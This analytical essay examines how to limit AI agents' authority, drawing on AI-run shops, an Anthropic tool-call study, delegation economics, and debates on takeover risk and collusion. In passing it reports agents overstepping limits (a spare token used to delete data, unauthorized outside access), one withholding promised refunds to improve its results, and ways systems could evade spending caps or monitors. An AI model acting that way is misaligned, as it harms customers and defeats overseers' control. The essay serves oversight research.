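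Andon Labs' founders made the company's largest commitment themselves rather than leaving it to Luna. They signed a three-year lease for Andon Market at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent totals $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's $100,000 budget. If it came out of that budget, the money would last only about 13 months, even if the shop bought nothing else. The company could owe the rest of the rent even if Luna stayed within its limit.

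Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). This protects the workers, but it makes the company responsible for how Luna treats them. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. The dismissal may have been fair, but an unfair one could lead to a legal claim against Andon Labs, and a credit card limit would not reduce it.

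An AI's mistakes can also waste other people's time. Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, applied to the Swedish police for a permit to put tables outside and included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. Officials had to deal with a useless application, and the time they spent on it doesn't appear in the café's accounts.

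Sometimes an agent harms people by spending too little. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) notes that in an earlier simulation of a vending machine business, an agent promised customers refunds and never paid them. Keeping the money made the agent's results look better and left it further below any spending cap.

Controlling these harms requires limits on what an agent can agree to, such as a rule that only a person may sign contracts or hire and dismiss workers. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a spending cap, because an agent can make a binding promise in an ordinary email. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. A bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the agent's limit, but an email provider has no reason to stop a message to a customer in which the agent agrees to buy 400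 pounds of onions at a fixed price.

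## How much value the limits preserve: a million tool calls and a purchasing experiment

A limit takes away little of an agent's value if the agent rarely needs to do what the limit forbids. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some reason to think this is often the case. It examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person's approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

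These figures suggest, but don't establish, that a company could gain protection while giving up little value by having a person approve less than 1% of its agents' actions and letting the agents take the rest freely. The figures are a model's estimates, and the share of actions that a limit blocks can be a poor guide to the share of value lost.

### How Claude rated the calls

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' data, so Claude rated the calls. For each one, it read the customer's instructions to the agent and the conversation up to that point. It judged whether a person was involved, whether there were safeguards and whether anyone could undo the action.

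Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent acted. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging a single action. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. Calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2, which seems low for trades with real money, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

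When Anthropic checked a set of Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said that no person was involved. It sometimes reported a person who wasn't there, perhaps because the agent was processing a message that somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude may also have missed safeguards it couldn't see, such as a limit on refunds in a customer's payment system that the agent's instructions didn't mention. The true share of calls with at least one safeguard could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.

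The 0.8% figure is harder to check, because a tool call alone may not show whether anyone can undo it. A "migrate diff" command wiped a personal website's database, for example, but a model could easily have rated that command as reversible. Other ratings overstate the risk. Anthropic believes many of the calls that seemed to steal data came from safety tests, in which nothing real was at stake.

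Anthropic also had to rate each call separately, because it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same task. So it can't say how many tasks included an irreversible action, which a company would need to know before requiring approval for every such action.

### Mostly software, and mostly in early 2026

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers were the first to build and use agents on a large scale, and they can check the results fairly easily by running the code. Checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, and Anthropic thinks this could slow the adoption of agents in those fields.

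Sampling by tool call also overrepresents software. A coding agent that edits files fifty times is counted fifty times, while an agent that books a restaurant with two calls is counted twice. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, therefore overstates the difference. About half of the calls were outside software, and agents in those fields may do more work per call.

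Software's large share of tool calls probably lowers the proportion of irreversible actions, since programmers keep old versions of their code. Suppose 0.2% of software calls and 1.4% of other calls are irreversible. If each group makes up half the calls, the average is 0.8%. If software's share fell to a fifth, the average would rise to about 1.2%, even though no agent had become more dangerous.

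Anthropic doesn't seem to have repeated the count. Its closest follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes releasing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Work on live systems offers more chances to do something permanent, so the 0.8% figure may already be too low for Claude Code.

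### Why 0.8% of actions is not 0.8% of value

Suppose each of an agent's actions has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The chance that a task of 100 actions contains no irreversible action is

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

so about 55% of such tasks would contain at least one. With tasks of 300 actions, the share would be about 91%. A rule that blocked irreversible actions completely would then stop most long tasks from being finished, although it would affect fewer than one action in a hundred.

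Irreversible actions are not really independent, so their 0.8% share of all actions doesn't determine how many tasks a rule restricting them would interfere with. Suppose ten tasks of 100 actions each include eight irreversible actions in total. All eight may belong to one task that consists of writing to eight customers, in which case the rule interferes with a tenth of the tasks. If eight of the tasks each end with an email to a customer, it interferes with eight of the ten.

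The second pattern is common because many tasks produce their value at the end. An agent might use 99 calls to study a customer's contract, compare prices and write a renewal offer, then one call to send it. The customer can't accept the offer until somebody sends it, so the task's whole value depends on 1% of the calls.

A company can keep that value by having a person read the offer and send it. Suppose the agent saves an employee two hours and checking the offer takes ten minutes. The company still keeps 110 minutes of the saving, or about 92%. If the employee has to reread the contract to check the offer, that might take an hour and a half, and most of the saving disappears. How much value the limit loses therefore depends on how hard the result is to check and how soon somebody can check it.

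Figures from Anthropic suggest that people's time is already scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even in non-technical jobs, employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

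The 80% includes time agents spend waiting for a new task or an answer to a question, as well as for approval, so it doesn't mean that limits reduce the output of Anthropic's agents by four fifths. One employee may also run several agents at once, and an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee.

The 0.8% figure also comes from agents that already had limits. A company that doesn't trust an agent with payments gives it no payment tool, so the agent makes no payments for Claude to count. If the company provided the tool, the share of irreversible actions would rise. The count also can't measure how much useful work companies never let agents attempt.

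The safeguards are also spread unevenly. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If complex tasks are also the most valuable, the average overstates how closely people watch the work that matters most to a business.

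### What agents could do and what users let them do

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

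The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers from this that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks, and that existing models could already have worked for longer. It also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

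Anthropic contrasts these working times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need and a model may work much faster. METR's tests also had no real consequences. A 50% success rate is a poor reason to hand over five-hour tasks unless the user can easily tell which ones failed, so some of the gap between what models can do and what users let them do may be sensible caution.

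The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have also argued that models can do more than people ask of them. They may be right, but OpenAI and Microsoft, like Anthropic, earn more when customers use agents more.

Looser permissions would remove only some of the interruptions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed stretches of work by the reason Claude Code stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to get test results or other information about a problem in 21%, to clarify a request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Only the last two reasons, 23% in total, clearly concern what the agent is allowed to do.

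The June study found a similar division of labour. By Claude's reading of the sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. No software enforces this division, but it suggests that users can keep control of the aim while delegating most of the work.

How much employees can usefully delegate depends on how well they know the subject. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success verified by evidence, such as a passing test, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. One limit for all employees may therefore be too tight for some and too loose for others.

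Anthropic also estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October and April, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace. It couldn't observe whether anyone used the results. Its figures therefore describe work that appeared valuable and was done under the existing limits. They don't show how much more the agents would have produced with fewer limits.

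### The best cap for an agent that wants to overspend

Economists have studied the closely related problem of how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström analysed it in the 1970s. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes a principal, such as an employer, who chooses a set of permitted decisions and lets a better-informed agent pick from it. The principal can't promise bonuses that depend on the agent's choice. That fits a company with an AI agent, since the company can usually change the agent's permissions more easily than its aims.

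Suppose an agent decides how much a shop spends on advertising each week. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The agent can work out θ from the sales records, but the owner doesn't have time to. The agent always wants to spend b more than the right amount. If it spends x, the shop's loss is the squared error

(x − θ)²

so spending $200 too much is as bad as spending $200 too little, and an error of $400 is four times as bad.

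Let b be 0.2, so that the agent always wants to spend $200 too much. The owner can fix the amount in advance, leave it to the agent or set a cap.

| Arrangement | What the agent spends | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Always 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | θ + 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Cap at 0.8 | θ + 0.2, but never more than 0.8 | 0.029 |

With no discretion, the loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12. With full discretion, the error is always 0.2, and its square is 0.04. With a cap c, the expected loss is

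L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the weeks when the agent spends as much as it wants, and the second covers the weeks when the cap stops it. The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when

c = 1 − b

With b at 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or $800. The cap limits the agent's spending whenever the right amount is above $600. In those weeks the right amount lies between $600 and $1,000 and averages $800, so the agent spends the right amount on average.

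Most of the benefit comes from letting the agent use what it knows. Full discretion removes 52% of the loss the shop would have with a fixed amount, and the cap raises this to 65%. But a cap below $600 is worse than none. At $600, the expected loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap. An owner who sets a $500 cap to be safe raises the expected loss to 0.056, because the shop misses too much of the advertising it needed.

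The value of a cap also depends on how far the agent's aims differ from the owner's. If the agent would overspend by only $50 without a cap, the best cap is $950, which reduces the loss by just 7% compared with full discretion. If it would overspend by $500, the best cap is $500. The agent would then spend at least $500 every week without the cap, so it always spends exactly the cap, and the owner could get the same result by fixing the amount. A cap is most useful between these extremes, when the agent's choices are informative but somewhat too high.

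A cap permits every amount in a range, and in this example no other set of permitted amounts does better. Alonso and Matouschek show that, more generally, a range is best if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. When the agent's bias changes sharply with the circumstances, the principal can sometimes do better by permitting only two amounts instead of a range.

The calculation assumes that the cap covers every way the agent can pay and that the only harm is the money spent. These are strong assumptions, and the onion contract proposed in Anthropic's shop would have violated the second.

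The example also assumes that the agent knows the right amount. Mona, the agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, didn't, and an agent like that should have less discretion. The owner also has to know the agent's bias, b. That may be possible after months with one model, but a new model could have a different bias, and a planted instruction could change the bias in a single week. Even without a cap, the agent in the example never overspends by more than $200. An agent with an unrestricted card could overspend by far more, so the gap between 0.040 and 0.029 understates the value of a cap in real use.

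### Purchasing officers in Punjab

An experiment in Pakistan's Punjab province tested what happens when officials get wider authority to spend. Procurement officers there buy supplies for public offices, and monitors check their purchases before payment. These checks are meant to prevent waste and corruption, but they also let monitors delay purchases.

For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to change this arrangement for some of 600 officers in 26 districts. They randomly assigned the officers to four groups: one was given some of the monitors' authority over purchases, one received financial rewards for good performance, one received both, and one continued as before. This design let them separate the effect of authority from the effect of pay.

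Wider authority on its own lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger under monitors who tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The financial rewards did little to lower prices, except where monitors approved purchases promptly. An officer probably can't get a better price, however large the reward, if the supplier expects to wait months for the money.

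In the advertising example, the owner sets the cap and has no interest except the shop's, but in Punjab the person who approved purchases had their own aims and habits, and giving that person more control could make the purchase worse. VoxDev's *Autonomy* argues that elaborate checks before purchases probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy combined with rigorous audits afterwards.

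The experiment suggests that a company using AI agents should consider the cost of slow approval and not assume that an extra approver makes spending more careful. If a purchasing agent finds a discount that ends at midnight and its manager approves the order the next morning, the company pays full price. Checking a sample of orders afterwards might work better if the company can return the goods or afford an occasional bad purchase.

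However, the 9% figure can't be applied to AI agents. The officers could lose their jobs or face punishment if a later audit found fraud, so such audits deter them more than they would a language model. Agents that share a model could also all make the same mistake within an hour, whereas officers make mistakes separately and at human speed.

The officers still had budgets and rules to follow, and their purchases could still be audited. The experiment therefore compared narrower authority with wider authority, and provides little evidence about unlimited authority. Its results support loosening limits that cause delay while keeping those that prevent the largest losses.

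Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of those losses. Suppose an agent with wider authority also saved 9% on 1,000 purchases that would otherwise have cost $100 each, for a total saving of $9,000. One fraudulent payment of $10,000 would more than cancel that saving, but a cap of $200 per purchase would block the payment and preserve almost all of the saving. The company could then drop prior approval for small orders without risking a large one.

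### Comparing the same agents under tight and loose limits

Benchmarks of rules on tool calls count the tasks that agents fail to complete, studies of pull requests measure how much faster output grows than review, and Anthropic has figures for pull requests under auto mode. None of these compares the output of the same agents under tight and loose limits across a whole business.

Anthropic writes in an engineering post that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company says its developers are more productive as a result, but it gives no measurement. It also acknowledges that the possible damage grows with the access, so engineers have to find ways to limit it.

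Wilmers and colleagues come closer to a measurement. They followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, programmers produced more code, salespeople closed more deals and legal staff processed more contracts. But the study compares more and less use of AI, so if an employee got a better model and wider permissions in the same month, it can't separate their effects on output.

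Changes in how people work make the problem harder. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. A company that loosens its agents' limits may see little benefit in the first month because employees still work as they did before. If it reorganises at the same time, it won't know how much of any improvement came from the looser limits.

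Laboratory tests can hold the agent constant, but those that vary its limits tend to measure either what the limits prevent or what they hinder, not both. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products. When the researchers removed a sentence about getting the user's agreement, the share of Claude Code runs that went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. OpenHands, a product designed to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, while the other three did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. These figures show that asking for permission can reduce overreach, but they don't measure how much useful work the agents finished or how long a user would have spent answering them.

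A better test would give similar teams the same agents and randomly assign tight limits to some teams and loose limits to others. It would run for months, so the teams had time to reorganise, and measure finished work, employees' time and the cost of every mistake.

Such a trial could measure extra output fairly well, but it might miss the losses that the limits exist to prevent. Suppose loose limits cause one disastrous loss for every 1,000 months of an agent's work. If 100 agents work under loose limits for six months, the chance that the trial sees no disaster is

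0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The loose limits would then seem to have only benefits. If a disaster did occur, the trial would overstate how often to expect one. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by planting harmless imitations of dangerous situations, as Anthropic did when it put fake commands in its testers' permission prompts. They would learn how often each set of limits stops a known danger, but would still have to estimate how often that danger arises in ordinary work.

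## The dispute over whether limited AI services can replace open-ended agents

Limits on an agent are easiest to defend when its task is narrow. If valuable work eventually requires an AI system that pursues broad goals in whatever way it chooses, companies will be under pressure to give up those limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that even extremely capable AI can work as a collection of limited services.

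### Many services with bounded tasks

Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI imagined a single agent that improves itself and then pursues a goal in the world. Drexler instead proposes many systems, each with its own task, that together can do anything such an agent could do. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

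Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A very good AI translator needs to know some history, chemistry and psychology because texts refer to them, but its task still ends when it has translated the text.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system with almost any long-term goal has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. He also argued that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Drexler uses the second argument to limit the scope of the first. A highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page, and more computers or a guarantee of survival next year wouldn't help it do that. Training that rewards translating quickly and with few resources would discourage the system from pursuing either.

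Drexler argues that even work nobody has planned for does not require an open-ended agent, because developing a new service is also a bounded task. Some systems would ask users what they need, and others would design and test the new service. The task would end when the service worked, and an existing service, such as a translator, would never have to rewrite itself.

Drexler's proposal covers more than advisory AI, because some services can be agents with stable, limited tasks. He warns that people could use the services to build a dangerous open-ended agent, and that a group of connected services might start to behave like one without anyone intending it. His main claim is that there is little practical reason to build such an agent, though he expects somebody to do so unless others actively prevent it.

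AI has since developed differently in one respect, in that a single general model now does many kinds of work. Claude models have written software, run a shop and checked other agents' commands. The model has no narrow task built in, so people have to limit it through the credentials, tools and budget they give it for each use. GitHub's coding agent is close to a service in Drexler's sense because it works on one repository for a limited time, although the model inside it could do much more.

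### The argument for letting systems act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern opposes the proposal that AI should only give information while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that systems free to act will outcompete such tools and will also become more intelligent.

The argument about competition relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a fraction h of the time, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole process becomes

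1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, the process can never run more than twice as fast, even with an infinitely fast computer.

People may also add less as the AI improves. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first the people chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

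Commercial pressure also favors open-ended agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about extinction risk from AI, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Gwern also argues that a system learns more if it can choose what to examine, which examples to study and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It became better than any person only after playing against itself and trying positions that weren't in the human games.

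The essay adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The same reasoning applies to limited authority. Let F be everything a free system may do, L the smaller set of actions open to a limited one, and V(a) the value of action a to the owner. Then

max V(a) over L ≤ max V(a) over F

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best available actions, and a system may not choose the best one. That is why the capped advertising agent did better than the uncapped one.

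Gwern's examples of learning also mostly fit within bounded tasks. AlphaGo could explore freely without any power to act outside the game, and a system that selects its own training images doesn't need to be able to spend money. Some things must be learned from real experience, such as how customers respond to an offer, but a company can allow small trials without granting unlimited authority.

The need for speed is a strong argument against human approval but a much weaker one against software limits. The essay cites Knight Capital to show that fast trading firms can't have many people in the process. But a loss limit connected to Knight's order program could have stopped the orders without waiting for a person. Competition may still push firms to loosen such limits if they block profitable actions, just as Claude Code users widened their agents' permissions to avoid interruptions.

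### A contract and a network attack

Suppose a lawyer takes 8 hours to draft a supply contract, a manager takes 1 hour to check it, and the supplier takes 32 working hours to reply. The whole process takes 41 hours. An AI service that drafts the contract in a few minutes would cut the total to about 33 hours. If it could also send the contract without the manager's check, the total would fall to about 32 hours, which saves a further 3%.

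The company gains little by letting the service sign contracts, and it could be bound for years by a clause nobody read. The system would also learn little from signing, since a bad clause may cause no trouble until a dispute several years later. It could learn sooner from lawyers' changes to its drafts, which requires no authority to sign. A firm with thousands of nearly identical contracts might find the manager's time too expensive, but it could let the service sign only contracts that use a standard text and fall below a fixed value.

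Defending a computer network is more favourable to Gwern's argument. Suppose a malicious program enters one computer, and the number of infected computers doubles every 10 seconds. If a person needs three minutes to read the alert and approve a response, the program could by then have infected

2¹⁸ = 262,144

computers, which is more than most companies own. An automatic defence that responds after 20 seconds would face only four.

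Drexler accepts that AI should control decisions like these. He distinguishes fast tactical actions from strategic choices, which people usually have more time to make. A company could decide in advance that its defence service may disconnect up to 50 computers for 15 minutes each, after which they reconnect unless a person objects. A false alarm would then cause at most 12.5 computer-hours of downtime, and nobody would have to approve each action.

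The cap that limits the damage from false alarms could also make the defence fail. If the service took a minute to detect the program, it would find 64 infected computers but could disconnect only 50. The other 14 would keep spreading the infection, and within 20 seconds the network would have 56 infected computers. The company could let the service exceed its cap when two independent detectors agree, but an attacker who learned of this rule might try to trigger it and make the company shut down its own network.

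Neither task needs an open-ended goal. In network defence, a person cannot approve each action, but software can still restrict the defence to permitted actions. An unrestricted agent would do better if an attack required a response nobody had thought to permit, such as rewriting a faulty program during the attack.

Drexler's incentives argument is weaker for goals that owners prefer to leave open-ended. Someone who wants to get rich may not want to divide that aim into tasks and supervise each one. Drexler says agents built to maximise money present particularly difficult problems. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, was given roughly this goal, but with a fixed budget.

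### Whether there is only one try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues that this method won't work for the most dangerous systems. The first serious failure of a system strong enough to kill everyone may leave nobody to learn from it. People therefore have to judge such a system from tests of weaker ones, which can be run safely, or from tests in which it couldn't do that much harm.

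Yudkowsky expects those tests to be a poor guide. A more intelligent system will find options that its predecessors did not, and one that understands it is being tested may behave well until it no longer has to. Developers also can't remain safe by stopping at weak systems, because somebody else will eventually build a stronger one.

A calculation shows what tests can and can't establish. If a system caused harm in 0.3% of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 independent tests would be

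0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 1,000 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. But this holds only for cases that resemble the tests. If the system behaved well because its limits would have stopped anything else, the result says little about what it would do if it could escape them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power over the world. They reject the idea of a sudden transfer of power, because organisations normally grant power gradually and are unlikely to give larger responsibilities to a system that fails at small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control by extending existing methods, including least privilege, audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns.

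Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between them in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI could take over and that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he disputes that people can learn little beforehand, because researchers can deliberately produce failures in weaker systems, study them and test remedies. He also expects AI to speed up safety research before it can overpower humanity, and argues that checking a research result is usually much easier than producing it. He still worries that developers could build stronger systems without solving the problems they had found.

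The disagreement stems from different premises. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a large change between the last system whose failure people can survive and the first whose failure they can't, and it requires that a capable system can gain power nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires that AI systems continue to get power mostly from people who grant it, in steps small enough for each fault to appear before the next step. Christiano's argument requires that weaker systems fail in ways similar enough to stronger ones for developers to learn from, and that developers take the time to do so.

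The PocketOS case offers a little support to both sides. The agent found a token that gave it power its user had never knowingly granted, which counts against the assumption that power comes only from deliberate grants. But PocketOS recovered its data and Railway soon changed its API, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The agent didn't try to hide the deletion or prevent the recovery, so the case isn't evidence of what would happen with a system that did.

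Christiano's view of what people can learn seems more convincing to me than the claim that they can learn almost nothing, because researchers can already produce and study many relevant failures. It is much less certain whether the lessons would be enough for the first system able to overpower humanity. Extending authority gradually is reasonable under any of these views, but it allows many tries only while each failure is small enough to correct.

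Drexler argues that if people have already used highly capable AI services to strengthen their defences, an uncontrollable agent that appears later would not necessarily be able to take over. This requires the defensive services to come first and to keep working for their users.

Drexler thinks people can prevent such services from colluding against them. Collusion is harder among many systems with different histories, information and roles, especially if any of them could expose the others and none remembers earlier tasks. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate anyway, by reasoning about one another's code. A company that runs thirty copies of the same model gives up much of the diversity that Drexler's argument depends on.

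### Permissions that combine across agents

Agents can combine their powers without intending to conspire. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents. The method looks for agents that can influence each other, then checks what each pair could do together.

A hypothetical shop has two departments, Support and Finance, and two agents. The refund agent may pay a refund only after the approval agent has put it on an approved list.

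| Agent | Can read | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Customer messages (Support) | Case notes (Support), payment system (Finance) |
| Approval agent | Case notes (Support), order ledger (Finance) | Approved list (Finance) |

Each agent's permissions look sensible. The refund agent can't approve its own refunds, and the approval agent can't pay anyone.

The first step is to look for a resource that one agent can write to and the other can read. The case notes are such a resource, so the refund agent may be able to influence the approval agent.

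The second step measures how far apart the agents' powers are. For two different resources, Parisel defines the distance as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources. The whole shop has depth 0 and each department has depth 1. F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2, and the more sensitive resource determines it. Let F be 1.75 for any pair that includes the payment system and 1.2 for the others.

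The method compares everything the refund agent can write to with everything the approval agent can read. The largest distance is between the payment system and the case notes:

d = 1.75 × 2⁻¹ = 0.875

The payment system and the order ledger are both in Finance, so their distance is only 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.22. If the shop sets its threshold at 0.5, any pair of resources in different departments counts in this example. The distance of 0.875 is above the threshold, so the method records a link from the refund agent to the approval agent.

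The third step compares that link with the shop's approval rules. The pair fails the test because the refund agent can influence the approval agent, which controls payments the refund agent tries to make. Parisel calls this decision manipulation.

For example, a customer might falsely write that a manager has promised a full refund. The refund agent copies the claim into the case notes, the approval agent approves the refund based on those notes, and the refund agent pays. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the shop's two supposedly separate checks both rely on the customer's claim.

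The shop could remove the link by letting the approval agent read only the order ledger, which the refund agent can't change. The approval agent would then reject the false claim, but it would also miss a true report that a tablet had arrived broken. A person could handle those cases, though this would add some delay.

In Parisel's example, two pairs of agents fail even though every agent in them meets a separate limit on how broad its powers can be. Detecting such pairs is the method's main advantage over checking one agent's permissions at a time. He assumes that agents that can message each other directly can influence each other in both directions, because an agent that receives a task can send back a misleading result.

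Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company's agents. A failed test identifies a combination that somebody should review, but doesn't prove that the agents could misuse it in practice. The method ignores the order and timing of actions, and doesn't measure how different reading a resource is from deleting it. It also depends on people listing every resource and approval rule correctly. A hundred agents that can all message one another have 9,900 possible one-way links, so using many small services could produce more warnings than anyone can review.

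### Advice that people carry out

A system without any permissions can still cause harm if people follow its advice. Gwern points out that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that a tool's summary may leave out an important drawback. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's advice could lead people to use it as an agent. Someone might ask an AI for the most effective plan that uses the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most useful, so the best plan could involve giving it more to do.

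Drexler's remedy is to change how developers score advice. Suppose a system recommends a contract that would be worth $100,000 to a company, after allowing for its risks. The manager has a 40% chance of accepting the recommendation if it describes the risks and a 90% chance if it leaves them out. If the developer rewards the system for results, the honest version would have an expected score of $40,000 and the misleading one $90,000, so training would favour leaving out the risks.

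Drexler would score the advice by how well things would go if the manager accepted it. Both versions then score $100,000, so leaving out the risks doesn't raise the score. The developer still needs a reliable estimate of the contract's value, which is hard to get if only the system understands the contract. Drexler also concedes that companies competing for customers may prefer systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

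A second lawyer who hasn't seen the system's summary could read the full contract. This is slower than trusting the summary, but it makes the lawyer's approval an independent check. People can't check a network defence system's decisions this way when it has seconds to act, so they have to examine its rules and test it before an attack.

### Mistakes and systems that work against their limits

Software that enforces limits can have faults. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached outside systems without authorization. A limit's reliability also depends on the people and programs that maintain it, and coding agents may increasingly write the software that confines other agents. If nobody reviews that code closely, a fault in an access check could go unnoticed.

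How much such a fault matters depends on whether the agent is searching for a way in. Suppose a programmer has mistakenly left open one of 1,000 routes to a restricted database. An agent that tries one route at random by mistake has a 0.1% chance of getting in, but with the same software, an agent that tries every route will find the open one.

Limits work well against most errors. For example, as long as a spending cap holds, its owner can calculate the largest possible loss in advance. The owner cannot rely on that calculation if the system tries to defeat the cap, because the system may find another account, persuade an employee to raise the cap, or alter the software that tracks spending.

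An agent can search for a way around its limits without being hostile. The one at PocketOS was only trying to finish a routine task. Removing spare credentials would protect against much of this behaviour. A system that deliberately conceals its aims is harder to guard against, because it could follow the rules throughout its tests and wait until breaking them would succeed.

Developers can first ask skilled people, or other AI systems, to try to break the limits. Such tests find many faults, and each repair makes escape harder. But the testers may miss a route that a more capable system would find, and if that system is of the kind Yudkowsky describes, there could be no chance to correct the failure.
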